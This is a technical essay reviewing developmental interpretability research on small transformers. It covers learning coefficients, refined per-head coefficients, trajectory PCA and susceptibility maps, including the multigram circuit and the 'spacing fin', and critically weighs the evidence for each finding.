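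A small example shows why this could lower the LLC. Suppose ten parameters u₁ to u₁₀ feed one activation, w is the normalization weight that multiplies it, and the loss is w²(u₁² + … + u₁₀²), so the model does best when this activation contributes nothing. If w is 1, the loss is zero only when all ten u's are zero. Each u contributes 1/2 to λ, so λ is 5. If w is 0, the loss is zero whatever values the u's take. Only w contributes, so λ is 1/2. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the collapse explains part of the LLC's fall, but leave open how much.

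The changes inside the model don't line up neatly with the stage boundaries. In the first version's more detailed chronology, the normalization weights start shrinking between steps 23,000 and 40,000, while the LLC is still rising, and the first of them reach zero only after step 80,000. The token and position embeddings also start to lose dimensions before step 40,000, and several attention heads settle into patterns that no longer depend on the input. The decline on large inputs happens mostly between steps 75,000 and 130,000. None of these changes starts at step 40,000, where the LLC peaks. The peak can still be a meaningful boundary, because it marks the point where simplification begins to outweigh growth, and both can be under way on either side of it. But an analyst can't expect to find the cause of a peak by comparing the checkpoints immediately before and after it.

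The LLC contributed only part of this finding. It showed roughly when a change occurred that the loss barely registered, and nothing in the formula for ridge regression suggests that normalization weights should vanish. But the researchers located the change by looking through the weights, and they found its effect on large inputs by choosing to test them. They found that the model had become less robust and had simpler parameters, but they have not identified a circuit behind either change. They report no intervention that ties the collapse to the falling LLC, and they leave the search for a causal connection to future work. Retraining the model with its normalization weights fixed at 1 would directly test whether the LLC still falls without the collapse. Even so, this is closer to discovery than the induction-head result, because the LLC curve gave the researchers a reason to examine a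 part of training that looked finished.

### Seeds, thresholds and the Hessian

Hoogland and colleagues trained the regression model with five random seeds. The stages came in the same order each time, with boundaries at slightly different steps. In the first version of the paper, they presented this as a strong form of universality, the idea that similar structures develop in networks that differ in their architecture, data or seed. In the later version, they make a smaller, better supported claim and call the two models "case studies".

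The number of stages is also less fixed than their order. With a looser tolerance for what counts as a plateau, the procedure adds candidate boundaries at 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000 steps, which raises the number of stages from five to nine. Some of the extra boundaries correspond to changes in behaviour, such as the one near step 23,000, when the model stops getting better at using later examples.

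The first version compares the LLC with two Hessian statistics, the largest eigenvalue (the curvature in the steepest direction) and the trace (the total curvature over all directions). These statistics did not show two of the four main boundaries. Curvature and the LLC rose together until about step 20,000. Then the curvature began to fall, while the LLC kept rising for another 20,000 steps. At about step 120,000 the curvature began to rise again, although the LLC was still falling. Hoogland and colleagues explain that the steepest directions dominate both Hessian statistics and hide finer differences in degeneracy.

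They add that the computation needed to estimate an LLC grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas the full Hessian grows with the square of that number. This is a practical advantage, but the comparison of boundaries slightly favors the LLC because it uses the LLC's own boundaries as the list of things to find, so the LLC can't miss any. The curvature levels off near step 20,000, close to the change in how the model uses later examples, and the LLC procedure marks that change only with the looser tolerance.

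### Following the outputs through training

The first version used a second probe that needs no target, trajectory principal component analysis, which the team called "essential dynamics" after a method from molecular biology. They ran each checkpoint on the same inputs and recorded its outputs as a long list of numbers. Each list is a point in a high-dimensional space, and training traces a path through that space. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points vary most. Each later direction is the one with the most variation among those at right angles to all the earlier ones. In the regression model, the first three directions captured 65%, 8% and 5% of the variation.

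They then plotted the path against each pair of directions and looked for moments when it turned sharply or circled a fixed point. Where this happened in all three plots at once, they inferred a "form", their term for an input-output function that the network circles for a while before moving on. They suggest that a form may be an imperfect but easily learned shortcut that training favours for a time.

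Researchers can interpret the content of a form, which they can't do with the LLC of a whole model. In the language model, Hoogland and colleagues found that the function at the first form had its highest values mostly on tokens that come just before a new word, and its lowest mostly on tokens in the middle of a word. They paraphrase it as a heuristic for keeping words short. Their other scores for that model measured word pairs, common sequences and attention patterns, so this is a modest example of finding something that nobody had set out to measure. The second form matched repeated sequences of the kind that induction heads predict.

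For the regression model, they found four forms, at about 2,500, 34,500, 106,000 and 169,000 steps, and did not interpret them. They count the first three as support for the boundaries at 1,000, 40,000 and 126,000, but the match is loose. The first form appears 2.5 times as late as its boundary, the fourth falls in the middle of LR4, and no form appears near the boundary at 320,000. With four forms and four boundaries in one run, a couple of near matches could easily be due to chance.

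A more general reason for caution is that PCA produces smooth waves even from a random walk in many dimensions, which isn't developing towards anything. The first component is half a cosine wave, the second a full one, and the third one and a half. Plotting one against another gives a Lissajous curve, an arc or loop with clear turning points that don't correspond to any event in the walk. Hoogland and colleagues therefore say that researchers should treat such curves as the "null hypothesis" for a training path. In a long random walk, the first three components carry about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variation. The language model's shares were 56%, 15% and 7%. So it isn't evidence of structure when a few components capture most of the variation, though the similar shares don't make the model's training a random walk.

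They respond that a form has to appear in every plot at once, and that only parts of the path resemble random-walk waves. They also checked the forms' coordinates against the height of each component over time, and most were close. These checks mainly address the worry that smoothing created the features. Sparse checkpoints can also mislead, as with a sharp corner in the earlier plots by Olsson and colleagues that became a smooth bend when the new study used more checkpoints. The later version of the paper uses only the LLC to divide training into stages.

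### A general solution that forms and is then replaced

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) gave trajectory PCA a better test in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained 24 transformers of 2.65 million parameters from the same starting point for 150,000 steps each. The models differed only in the number of distinct tasks in their training data, which ranged from 1 to 32,768, with one further model trained on an unlimited number.

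A model trained on a limited set of tasks has two good strategies. It can memorise the tasks, check how well each one fits the examples so far, and predict with an average weighted by fit. This gives the lowest possible loss on the training distribution but fails on tasks outside the set. Or it can use ridge regression, which ignores the set and also works on new tasks. The advantage of memorising shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

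Models trained on 16 to 128 tasks used both strategies in turn. Their loss on new tasks fell towards the level of ridge regression, then rose as they memorised. This loss was lowest at step 2,570 with 16 tasks and at step 14,700 with 128. Models trained on 362 tasks or more approached ridge regression and stayed there. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal had already reported that the general solution can appear and then disappear, so Carroll and colleagues knew what to look for. They could test whether a probe with no information about either strategy would reveal the switch.

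They ran PCA on the outputs of all 24 models together, with 2,203 checkpoints per model. The inputs were 512 sequences from a single task that every training set included, so the analysis used no new tasks. It also didn't use either of the ideal predictors. The first component mostly tracked the loss on that task. The second aligned with the difference between memorising and ridge regression. In the models that switched, the path bent towards ridge regression and then turned towards the memorising solution.

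This is an impressive result for a method with no target. The general solution showed up in the models' answers on a familiar task, so someone who had never thought of testing new tasks would still have seen the bend, though they would have struggled to interpret it. Carroll and colleagues could name the second component because they could plot the two ideal predictors in the same space. They also warn that random walks produce such turning points, and they consider theirs meaningful only because the loss on new tasks turns at the same time. Someone looking for an unknown structure would not have that second measurement. The first two components covered only 27.5% of the variation, and the curves looked fairly different when the team used only evenly spaced checkpoints.

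The comparison between models partly makes up for this. Changing the number of tasks in the training data makes the general solution peak earlier or later, or never be replaced, and the turning points in the second component moved accordingly. The late stages of the smaller regression model have no such check. PCA therefore showed when the changes happened, and this timing held up under an intervention, but identifying the solutions depended on knowing the candidates. PCA couldn't show where in the models the changes happened, because it used only their outputs.

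This study used the LLC for a different purpose. Carroll and colleagues explained the switch by the free energy trade-off between loss and λ. With few tasks, memorising should have both a lower loss and a lower λ than ridge regression, so a model should go straight to memorising. With an intermediate number, memorising should have a lower loss but a higher λ, so the model should learn ridge regression first. With very many tasks, memorising lowers the loss so little that the model shouldn't leave ridge regression before the run ends. This pattern was already known when they proposed the explanation. The riskier prediction was that the λ for memorising should rise with the number of memorised tasks and overtake the value for ridge regression about where the switching starts.

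Their main test estimated λ only once per model, at the end of training, so it could not show when the switch happened. The estimates rose with the number of tasks and crossed the ridge value about where the theory predicted. Above 32 tasks they levelled off, which the team had not expected. Those models may have memorised incompletely.

The theory also implies that a model trained on any finite number of tasks should eventually move away from ridge regression, yet the models trained on 362 or more showed no sign of doing so. Carroll and colleagues consider limited capacity, too little training, loss of the ability to keep learning, and a real difference between Bayesian inference and ordinary training as explanations, but reach no firm conclusion. They also note that the smaller terms in the free energy formula, which they assumed would cancel, could allow λ to fall as it did in LR3 and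 LR4.

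## Learning coefficients for single attention heads

When the regression model's LLC fell late in training, Hoogland and colleagues knew when something was changing but not where, so they had to search the network's weights to find the collapse. An LLC for each component would narrow such a search. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimated one for every attention head in the two-layer language model, and also varied the data used to measure the loss. They report a previously unidentified circuit, the one Filan had in mind when he introduced his interview with Hoogland.

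### Restricting the parameters and changing the data

Divide the parameters of a checkpoint w₀ into v₀, which belong to one head, and u₀, which are all the rest. Weight refinement keeps u₀ fixed and varies only the head. Among the settings v near v₀, take those whose loss is within ε of the checkpoint's, and call their volume vol(ε). The refined LLC is

λ(w₀; v, q) = −lim log₂[ vol(ε/2) / vol(ε) ] as ε → 0

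The learning coefficient for a single head is the same exponent as before, computed in fewer dimensions because only that head's parameters vary. The letter q stands for the data used to measure the loss. Data refinement lets all the parameters vary but measures the loss on something other than the training data, such as computer code. Varying only one head's parameters and also changing the data gives a coefficient for one head on one kind of data.

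The sampler needs only small changes. It draws settings of the head from

p(v) ∝ exp( −nβ·L_q(u₀, v) − (γ/2)·‖v − v₀‖² )

and the estimate is again nβ times the samples' average excess loss, now measured on q. In practice, Wang and colleagues run SGLD with batches from q and cancel the part of each step that would change anything outside the head.

| Version | What varies | Loss measured on | A rise suggests | A fall suggests |
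|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-refined | One component | Training data | The component holds more information about the training text | It holds less, or has found a simpler way to do the same job |
| Data-refined | All parameters | Chosen data | The model holds more information relevant to those data | The model has simplified or dropped what it uses on them |
| Both | One component | Chosen data | The component matters more for those data | Its role there has shrunk, simplified or moved elsewhere |

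A head's learning coefficient can fall without the head losing its function. *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* describes small transformers whose whole-model LLC decreases as their heads specialise. In the language model, Wang and colleagues see heads specialise rapidly while their coefficients rise, then go through a period of refinement while the coefficients fall. They compare this to the way a developing brain overproduces synapses and then prunes them.

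The warnings about whole-model estimates also apply to single heads, and the problem with checkpoints that are not at a local minimum is worse here. Training on general text doesn't minimise the loss on code, so even a finished model will usually not be at a local minimum of the loss on code, which makes the estimate too low. A low value on unfamiliar data could therefore mean that the head is irrelevant to that data, or that a little training on that data would change the head a lot.

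Refined coefficients also don't add up to the coefficient of the whole model. For example, consider the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² at the point where both parameters equal 1. When both can vary, one can grow while the other shrinks, keeping the loss at zero along a curve, and λ is 1/2. When either parameter is fixed, the other still has a λ of 1/2, so the separate coefficients sum to 1. Estimating heads one at a time misses such joint changes, like those in the software comparison, where two modules could change their shared interface together. A refined LLC for one head may therefore show that the head changed, but it can't by itself show that two heads have started to work as a circuit.

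Each estimate used four chains of 200 samples. If each sample takes one SGLD step, the model's sixteen heads need 12,800 steps per checkpoint, about three times as many as the whole-model estimate in the earlier study. Each additional dataset needs another 12,800 steps per checkpoint. Wang and colleagues expect the compute for a full set of curves to grow in proportion to the number of heads, and otherwise to scale as it does for a whole-model curve.

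### Sixteen curves and four kinds of head

The model has eight heads in each layer. Wang and colleagues number layers and heads from zero, so head 1:5 is the sixth head of the second layer. At first the curves within a layer look alike, but during training they separate into a few distinct shapes.

To see whether the shapes meant anything, the team needed labels that didn't depend on the LLC. They replaced each head's output with its average, a form of ablation, and collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. They sorted these tokens by the pattern that would have predicted them, and combined the results with the standard scores for induction heads and previous-token heads. This gave two previous-token heads and one current-token head (which attends almost entirely to the token being processed) in layer 0, and two induction heads in layer 1. They labeled the other eleven heads "multigram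 heads" because removing them mostly affected multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens, possibly with gaps, such as "Associated Press" and "prevent … from".

K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then grouped the curves without access to the labels. With three groups in layer 0 and two in layer 1, its groups matched the labels exactly. A random division into groups of the same sizes would have a 1 in 168 chance of matching them in layer 0 and a 1 in 28 chance in layer 1. However, the researchers chose the number of groups by eye, because the usual statistics for choosing it worked poorly with only eight curves per layer. In layer 0, two of the four algorithms they tried put the current-token head with the previous-token heads when set to produce three groups.

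As a better test, the team trained the model with three more seeds and sorted the new curves using groups fitted to the original run. In layer 1, the two-way split picked out exactly the induction heads each time, even though two of the new models had only one. The sorting worked less well in layer 0, and in one run the current-token head never separated from the multigram heads. In some runs, the whole-model LLC did not fall between the multigram stage and the induction stage. This appears to conflict with Hoogland and colleagues' report that the first four stages appeared with every seed, though the two studies used different sampler settings. The coefficients of the multigram heads fell in every run, including those where the whole-model LLC did not.

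The heads' final coefficients provide the kind of evidence about complexity that the sceptic asked for, though the sample is small. Heads that follow a short rule, such as induction or bracket matching, ended with lower coefficients than heads that had memorised many multigrams. Among the multigram heads, five in one layer and six in the other, the number of different multigrams the team counted for each head accounts for about 80% of the variation in final coefficients within each layer.

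Measurements that take less compute show some of the same differences between heads. In the preprint with the same title, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) tracked how much the loss rose when they ablated each head. These scores also distinguished the previous-token heads and one of the induction heads, and at the end of training one version of them ranked the heads in almost the same order as the refined LLC. They showed more clearly than the refined LLC that head 0:0 was unusual for much of training, when it spread its attention over the spaces in the text. The Hessian trace also separated some groups of heads, but its peaks were harder to locate and its results on code were inconclusive. The refined LLC therefore adds little to ablation for sorting heads in a finished model. It is more useful for the shape of its curves over training and how they change with the data.

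### Code separates two induction heads

Code constantly repeats variable names and syntax, so induction should be especially useful there, while multigrams from news or ordinary prose should matter less. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted, and then found, that induction heads have higher coefficients on GitHub code than on general text, and that multigram heads have lower ones.

The team hadn't predicted how the two induction heads would differ. Heads 1:6 and 1:7 finished training with nearly identical coefficients on general text, but on code the coefficient for 1:6 was much higher. This suggested that 1:6 had specialised in the repeated patterns found in code. Consistent with this, the tokens whose predictions worsened most when the team ablated 1:6 involved more punctuation and special characters than those for 1:7.

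The curve for 1:6 on code also peaked several thousand steps later than the one for 1:7. To check whether the heads formed at different times, the researchers ablated each in turn and measured how much better the model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, a sign that it was using context. With 1:7 ablated, any improvement from induction had to come from 1:6, and vice versa. The improvements came at different times, matching the peaks on code.

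This finding is small but well supported. Existing scores had already put both heads under the same label, and the refined LLC showed a difference between them that the researchers then confirmed by other means. Wang and colleagues also found that coefficients measured on code distinguished the heads of the induction circuit from other heads in Pythia-70m, a larger pretrained model, with one exception among the induction heads.

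### The multigram circuit

The claimed discovery began with a question about how a two-layer model predicts complicated multigrams. Word pairs need no attention heads and many patterns with a gap need only one, but longer or nested patterns might need heads in different layers to work together. In the whole-model stages, the model behaves much like a one-layer transformer until roughly steps 6,500 to 8,500. Wang and colleagues therefore reasoned that any such cooperation would probably emerge around then, and that heads might have to stop handling simple multigrams to make room for it.

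They tested this with an unusual choice of data. They trained a one-layer transformer in the same way and used its predictions as the target. In place of the ordinary loss, they averaged over all positions in the text

D_KL( one-layer model's prediction ‖ two-layer model's prediction )

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two predictions agree and grows as they differ. A head's coefficient on this loss reflects how much it contributes to things that a one-layer model can also do.

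Early in training, these coefficients stayed close to those on ordinary text. They started to diverge between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and dropped most, relative to the ordinary values, in a group of heads that included the previous-token, current-token and induction heads. The team could explain the drop in these heads, because they start out predicting simple multigrams and later take on other functions. But the group also unexpectedly included the multigram heads in layer 0. Ablation indicated that these heads were mainly involved in multigram prediction throughout training, so it is unclear why they would matter less for matching a model that does little besides predict multigrams.

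Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads had begun to supply information to the multigram heads in layer 1, and looked for the change by ablating heads at step 8,500 and at the end of training, step 50,000. At step 8,500, head 0:7 helped to complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By the end, those words were no longer among the tokens it affected most, and removing it mainly hurt the prediction of closing brackets and quotation marks. Head 1:5 in the next layer specialises in the same predictions, and bracket patterns explain 98% of the tokens it affected most. Other patterns also moved between layers. Head 0:0 predicted "ago" in phrases like "one year ago" at step 8,500, but head 1:0 had taken this over by step 50,000.

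Two heads that affect the same tokens could still work independently. To test whether the layer 0 multigram heads feed head 1:5, Wang and colleagues used path patching. They ablated the layer 0 heads, recorded the resulting output of 1:5, and inserted that output into an otherwise unchanged run. Any damage in that run must therefore pass through 1:5 rather than through the layer 0 heads' other effects.

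The test sentences were synthetic and contained either plain brackets or quotation marks inside brackets. After "She left (early", the model only has to close the bracket. After "She left ('early", it has to close the quotation mark and then the bracket. On nested sentences, cutting this path raised the loss starting at about the time the team expected the change of role. On plain sentences, cutting it raised the loss somewhat while the induction heads were forming but had little effect by the end of training. Head 1:5 had apparently learned to close a single bracket without help from layer 0 but still depended on it for nested sentences.

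The remaining evidence comes from the weights. The K-composition score measures how strongly a later head, in deciding where to look, reads from the directions in which an earlier head writes:

‖W_QK · W_OV‖ / ( ‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖ )

Here the matrix W_QK determines where the later head attends, and W_OV determines what the earlier head writes. The score between the multigram heads of the two layers fell in the second stage of training and rose in the fourth. Each layer 0 head's scores with the layer 1 multigram heads moved together, so Wang and colleagues describe the whole set as one circuit.

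In the paper's abstract, the team claims to have discovered "a previously unidentified multigram circuit", but in the body they claim only evidence for one. The more cautious wording fits better. The proposed circuit joins five heads in layer 0 to six in layer 1, which makes thirty possible connections. The team used path patching to test the five layer 0 heads together, with a single layer 1 head as the receiver, on one kind of pattern. This is good causal evidence for a bracket-matching route into head 1:5, which is, as far as the team knows, the first circuit for nested brackets found in a transformer trained on natural language. The evidence for the other five receivers is mainly the composition scores and patterns that moved from one layer to the other. The team compared the curves and clusters between seeds, which doesn't establish whether the same circuit forms in every run.

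| Finding | What the refined LLC gave | Known beforehand? | Visible in the total loss? | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types of head | Timing and location | Yes | Only the induction bump | Ablation supplied most of the labels |
| Head 1:6 leans towards code | Timing, location and a clue to function | The head was known, its leaning was not | No separate sign of it | Ablation |
| Current-token head 0:5 | Location | Its attention pattern was known, its role was not | No | Ablation, which did not settle its role |
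| Multigram circuit | Timing and a group of heads | Cooperation was suspected, the heads were not | It overlaps with the induction bump | Path patching into one head |

Head 0:5 comes closest here to being a structure that nobody was looking for. Its curve differs from those of the other heads, and its composition with the layer 1 multigram heads rises sharply near the end of the fourth stage and drops again early in the fifth. Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand what it does. The methods showed that the head was unusual and when its connections changed, but nobody could identify its function from that.

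The refined LLC may not have been necessary for finding the multigram circuit either. A researcher could compute composition scores for every pair of heads at every checkpoint, without a dataset or sampling, and see the same turnaround. But without the drop in the layer 0 heads' refined LLCs, there would have been less reason to ask what the turnaround meant.

None of these interventions changed the course of training. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) shows what such an intervention could look like in a simpler setting, where the typical gap between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists, and how much the gaps vary, determine whether the model develops different types of specialised components. An equivalent test for the multigram circuit would be to remove nested brackets from the training text and see whether the layer 0 heads still change roles and whether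 their coefficients still fall.

### How much a dataset assumes

Weight refinement requires very few assumptions, since anyone can run through all the heads in a model without a theory about any of them. Choosing data requires more. Wang and colleagues picked code because they expected induction to matter there, and they built the one-layer comparison because they suspected that heads were working together across layers. In both cases, they had a hypothesis about what the model might be learning before they computed any curves, and bottom-up detection was supposed to avoid the need for one.

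A broad dataset, though, arguably assumes much less than a named circuit. An induction score can detect only induction, whereas a coefficient measured on code could respond to brackets, indentation, repeated names or many other features. The results partly support this. Researchers could find the induction head that favoured code without suspecting beforehand that there was one, and the fall in the layer 0 multigram heads' coefficients surprised the people who designed the measurement. Using the one-layer model as a reference assumes especially little, because the comparison depends only on what a simpler model can already do. Someone studying a larger network could likewise use a smaller one as the reference, without naming a skill.

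The obvious way to avoid choosing a dataset is to try many. Wang and colleagues estimated whole-model coefficients on a dozen besides the training text, including children's stories, Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts in four subjects, three human languages and three programming languages. Nearly all the curves, except those for the programming languages, looked like the original one shifted up or down. Someone with no interest in induction might therefore have followed up on code, but most of the other datasets added little. On several datasets the LLC fell between about steps 5,500 and 8,000 instead of between 6,500 and 8,500. The researchers attribute this more to a slightly higher nβ in the sampler than to the data, so a small change in that setting can apparently move a stage boundary by a thousand steps.

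Breadth also makes rare structure hard to detect. If a small change to a head raises the loss by 5 nats on one token in ten thousand, the effect is as hard to see in the coefficient as in the loss curve, since it adds only 0.015 to the coefficient at Wang and colleagues' nβ of 30. If one token in a hundred were affected, the same change would add 1.5, which might show up on a curve. Data refinement can therefore make a rare skill detectable, but collecting a dataset with a hundred times as many of the relevant tokens requires knowing roughly what the skill is for.

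## Mapping structure by how components respond to changes in the data

Susceptibilities treat every token in its context as a tiny dataset, so researchers don't have to choose a dataset. Each susceptibility measures how much one component's local loss geometry would respond if that token became slightly more common in that context. This gives every token a list of numbers, one per component, and researchers can look for tokens with similar lists without deciding beforehand which tokens belong together.

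### One number for each token and component

Baker and colleagues introduced the measure in 2025 at Timaeus, the organisation Hoogland directs. For a component C, a context x and a next token y, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov[ φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w) ]

Here ℓ_xy is the loss on that single token and L is the average loss. The term φ_C is the rise in average loss when only C's parameters move away from the checkpoint. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The samples come from SGLD, as they do for the LLC.

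Suppose the sampler returns two altered versions of each head, one that raises the average loss by 0.1 and one that raises it by 0.3. The two tokens are "Oyelaran" after the second "Captain" and "the" after "of". The table gives the rise in each token's loss under the two alterations, followed by the susceptibility.

| Head | Loss on "Oyelaran" | χ | Loss on "the" | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | +1.1, +3.3 | −0.10 | 0, 0 | +0.01 |
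| Previous-token head | +0.7, +2.1 | −0.06 | −0.1, −0.3 | +0.02 |
| Multigram head | 0, 0 | +0.01 | +0.5, +1.5 | −0.04 |

For the induction head and "Oyelaran", subtracting the average loss leaves 1.0 and 3.0. These values are 1 below and 1 above their mean, and the rises in average loss are 0.1 below and 0.1 above theirs, so the covariance is 0.1 and χ is −0.10. The vector for "Oyelaran" is (−0.10, −0.06, +0.01), and the vector for "the" is (+0.01, +0.02, −0.04).

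A negative value means that changes to the head that hurt the model overall hurt its prediction of this token even more, which makes sense if the head helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues describe such a head as "expressing" the token, and a head with a positive value as "suppressing" it. But a positive value doesn't always mean that the head makes the token less likely. The previous-token head in the example does, since damaging it makes "the" more likely. Damaging the induction head doesn't change the probability of "the", but the value is still positive because the formula compares each token with the average. A head's susceptibilities average to zero over the data, so some must be positive even if the head never makes any token less likely.

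Up to a constant, the covariance is also the rate at which the average of φ_C would change if the token became more common. If the data contained more repeated names, harmful changes to the induction head would increase the loss more, so the sampler would visit them less often and the average would fall.

### A map of the small language model

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) applied this to the two-layer attention-only transformer whose LLC curve has five stages. They made maps at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900, chosen using the LLC stages. For each map, they took 20,000 tokens in context from each of 13 collections of text, including code, court opinions, emails and mathematics problems. This gave 260,000 points with 16 coordinates each, one per attention head.

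To draw them, the team used UMAP, an algorithm that lays out points in fewer dimensions while keeping each point close to its nearest neighbours. They computed a three-dimensional layout and published flat views of it. They coloured each point by one of eight categories: word starts, word middles, word ends, numbers, delimiters such as brackets, formatting, spacing, and induction patterns. An induction pattern is a repeated pair of tokens in which the second rarely follows the first elsewhere.

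By the end of training, the points form a long, thin body with coloured bands, which the team named the "rainbow serpent". It is long because a single direction, running from tokens that most heads express to tokens that most heads suppress, accounts for 95% of the variation. The next direction accounts for only 2.6%, but it separates induction patterns from word endings, and the heads of the induction circuit stand out along it.

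This second direction shows the circuit forming. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, a period that includes the second half of the induction bump, the body thickens and the direction's share of the variation among induction tokens rises from 2.3% to 6.4%. So the map passes the calibration test and also gives some information about location. Baker and colleagues had found that a similar analysis of each layer picks out the previous-token, current-token and induction heads in all four seeds. This is a clue to the role of the current-token head 0:5, which the refined LLC had marked as unusual, but it doesn't show what the head contributes to the circuit.

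### The spacing fin

The other large change in the map involves spacing tokens, which include spaces, newlines and tabs. At first they are scattered along the body. By step 9,000 a group of them has separated from it. By step 17,500 the group has rejoined the body on one side. By the end of training it has rejoined on the other side too and sticks out like a fin.

The tokens in the fin follow runs of other spacing tokens. These runs get longer towards the outer edge, where some tokens follow hundreds of spaces. Near the body, the fin merges with ordinary single spaces on one side and with newlines on the other. Wang and colleagues had no score for any of these patterns, and they describe the fin as a previously unnoticed structure.

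Researchers already knew that head 0:0 attends to spaces for much of training, but nobody had connected this with the length of a run of spaces. Wang and colleagues don't say whether head 0:0 is involved in the fin.

The average susceptibility of spacing tokens begins to fall in both layers around step 1,000, so the fin probably starts to develop early in the second LLC stage. The maps show only that these tokens separated as a group between steps 900 and 9,000. That interval includes two LLC boundaries, neither of which is specific to the fin. An analyst with only the LLC curve would have had no reason to suspect that a separate structure for spaces was forming.

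All four seeds end up with a fin. In one other seed the tokens also break away and rejoin, but not in the remaining two, so the final structure seems more consistent across seeds than the path to it. The model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, probably helps produce the fin. Because its vocabulary is small, it often splits a long gap into many single spaces. With a different tokenizer, the model could have much less need to track these spaces.

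The paper's abstract describes the fin as "dedicated to counting space tokens". The evidence for counting is that the fin's points lie in order of run length, and the average responses of the 16 heads shift steadily as the minimum run length rises from 1 to 80. The second result doesn't depend on UMAP, so the heads do respond differently to long and short runs.

That does not show that the model counts. A head that spread its attention evenly over the last hundred tokens would also respond more strongly to 80 spaces than to 10, without keeping a count. Run length may also affect how predictable the next space is, which could account for part of the ordering. In the body of the paper, the team suggests more modestly that the model develops some way to tell spacing tokens apart and count them, possibly spread over many heads, and they say they cannot fully explain how this works. They did not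 ablate any heads to see whether the model loses track of run length.

### Removing the fin and growing another

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried to stunt the fin by retraining the model on altered text. They replaced every run of spaces with a single space, and every run of spaces ending in newlines with a single newline, but left tabs unchanged. They then mapped the retrained model on the original text, which still contained the long runs. The tokens that had made up the fin moved towards the tail of the serpent and spread out, and long runs no longer had an orderly relation to single spaces and newlines.

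They also tried to produce a new fin by changing the training data. They replaced about half of the closing curly brackets in the text with runs of 1 to 50 closing curly brackets, then retrained the model. Its map had a new fin of delimiter tokens, ordered by the number of delimiters before them. The researchers had predicted this shape before training, which makes their explanation more persuasive than one fitted to a shape they had already seen.

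The two experiments don't support the same conclusion equally well. The stunted model and the original model processed the same text, so the difference between their maps must come from training, specifically from experience with long gaps. But because long gaps were unfamiliar to the stunted model, it would have lacked any learned sensitivity to them, whether that involved counting or just expecting another space.

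The map with the delimiter fin used the altered text, which contains long runs of brackets that the original text lacks. Some of the fin could come from the new test tokens rather than from anything the model learned. The obvious control is to map the original model on the altered text, since retraining could not have created a delimiter fin that appeared there. Wang and Murfet do not report this control, and they trained only one model for each kind of fin.

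They also checked for side effects. The stunted model's loss was slightly higher than the original model's on the original text but nearly the same on text without long gaps, which suggests that the damage was mostly confined to runs of spaces. The delimiter model's loss on the original text was almost unchanged. Susceptibilities for numbers shifted somewhat in both models, so neither intervention affected only its target.

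I would therefore count the fin as a real, learned difference in how the model handles runs of spaces, but not yet as a circuit.

 The interventions show that it depends on the training data, but they don't show which heads produce it or what those heads compute.

Wang and Murfet picked both changes to the text by hand after studying the map. In their main experiment, they used the susceptibilities to choose the intervention. They scored training tokens along the second direction of variation, the one associated with induction, and multiplied the loss on the strongest induction tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 during retraining. They trained four models for each weight. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4 they formed earlier, and the models with a weight of 4 often had three instead of the usual one or two. The researchers confirmed this with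 the standard attention score for induction heads, which doesn't use susceptibilities.

In this retraining test, changing the data changed when a structure formed, and the measurement shifted with it. Most of the LLC studies lack such a test. However, the circuit was already well known. Nobody has yet shown that changing how common long gaps are changes when the spacing fin forms.

### Finding groups without a picture

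Wang and colleagues warn that UMAP doesn't preserve large-scale distances and tends to make all regions look equally dense. It can also produce false clusters when the number of neighbours is set too low. They therefore varied this number from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, and dismissed any feature that didn't appear in every version.

The fin passed, but the more common method, plotting the first three principal components, would have missed it. In that plot, the fin's tokens form a dense clump inside the body. Those components cover 98.4% of the variation, so whatever separates the fin lies in the remaining 1.6%. A structure with such a small share can still be real, since the induction direction accounts for only 2.6%.

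People also had to notice the fin. It stood out because the researchers had made spacing a category, so all its points had the same colour. A structure containing a few word endings, some numbers and an occasional bracket would have been much harder to see.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) replaced the visual search with a clustering algorithm that uses neither UMAP nor the categories. They worked mainly on Pythia-14M, the smallest model they studied from a public family of language models, and computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context.

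1. Rescale the data and subtract each token's average response over all components, since this average would otherwise dominate the distances.
2. Link each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer points.
3. Pick a token at random and rank the others by how often a random walk that keeps returning to the starting token would visit them.
4. Cut the ranking where the conductance is lowest. Conductance is the share of a group's total link weight that leads outside the group. If the links add up to 100 and those leading outside add up to 10, it is 0.1.
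5. Keep the group unless it has fewer than 20 members or includes nearly every token the walk could reach. Then repeat with the tokens that remain.

This produced 510 clusters. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, labelled them, and the researchers reviewed the labels. One cluster is labelled "Not clear". Many clusters separate different uses of one token, such as an asterisk for multiplication and an asterisk for italics, or opening and closing quotation marks. Others group different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject. The team checked 30 random examples from each of twelve clusters, and in seven of the clusters, more than 90% of the examples fitted the theme.

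Gordon and colleagues also offer a reason why such clusters should form. They break the data distribution down into patterns, which they call modes, and show that

χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) · χ_αβ − constant

Each s depends only on the data and measures how much a pair of patterns, one in the context and one in the continuation, accounts for this token following this context. Each χ_αβ is the model's response to that pair. Two tokens therefore get similar vectors if they follow their contexts for similar reasons, or if they differ only in a pattern the model hasn't learned.

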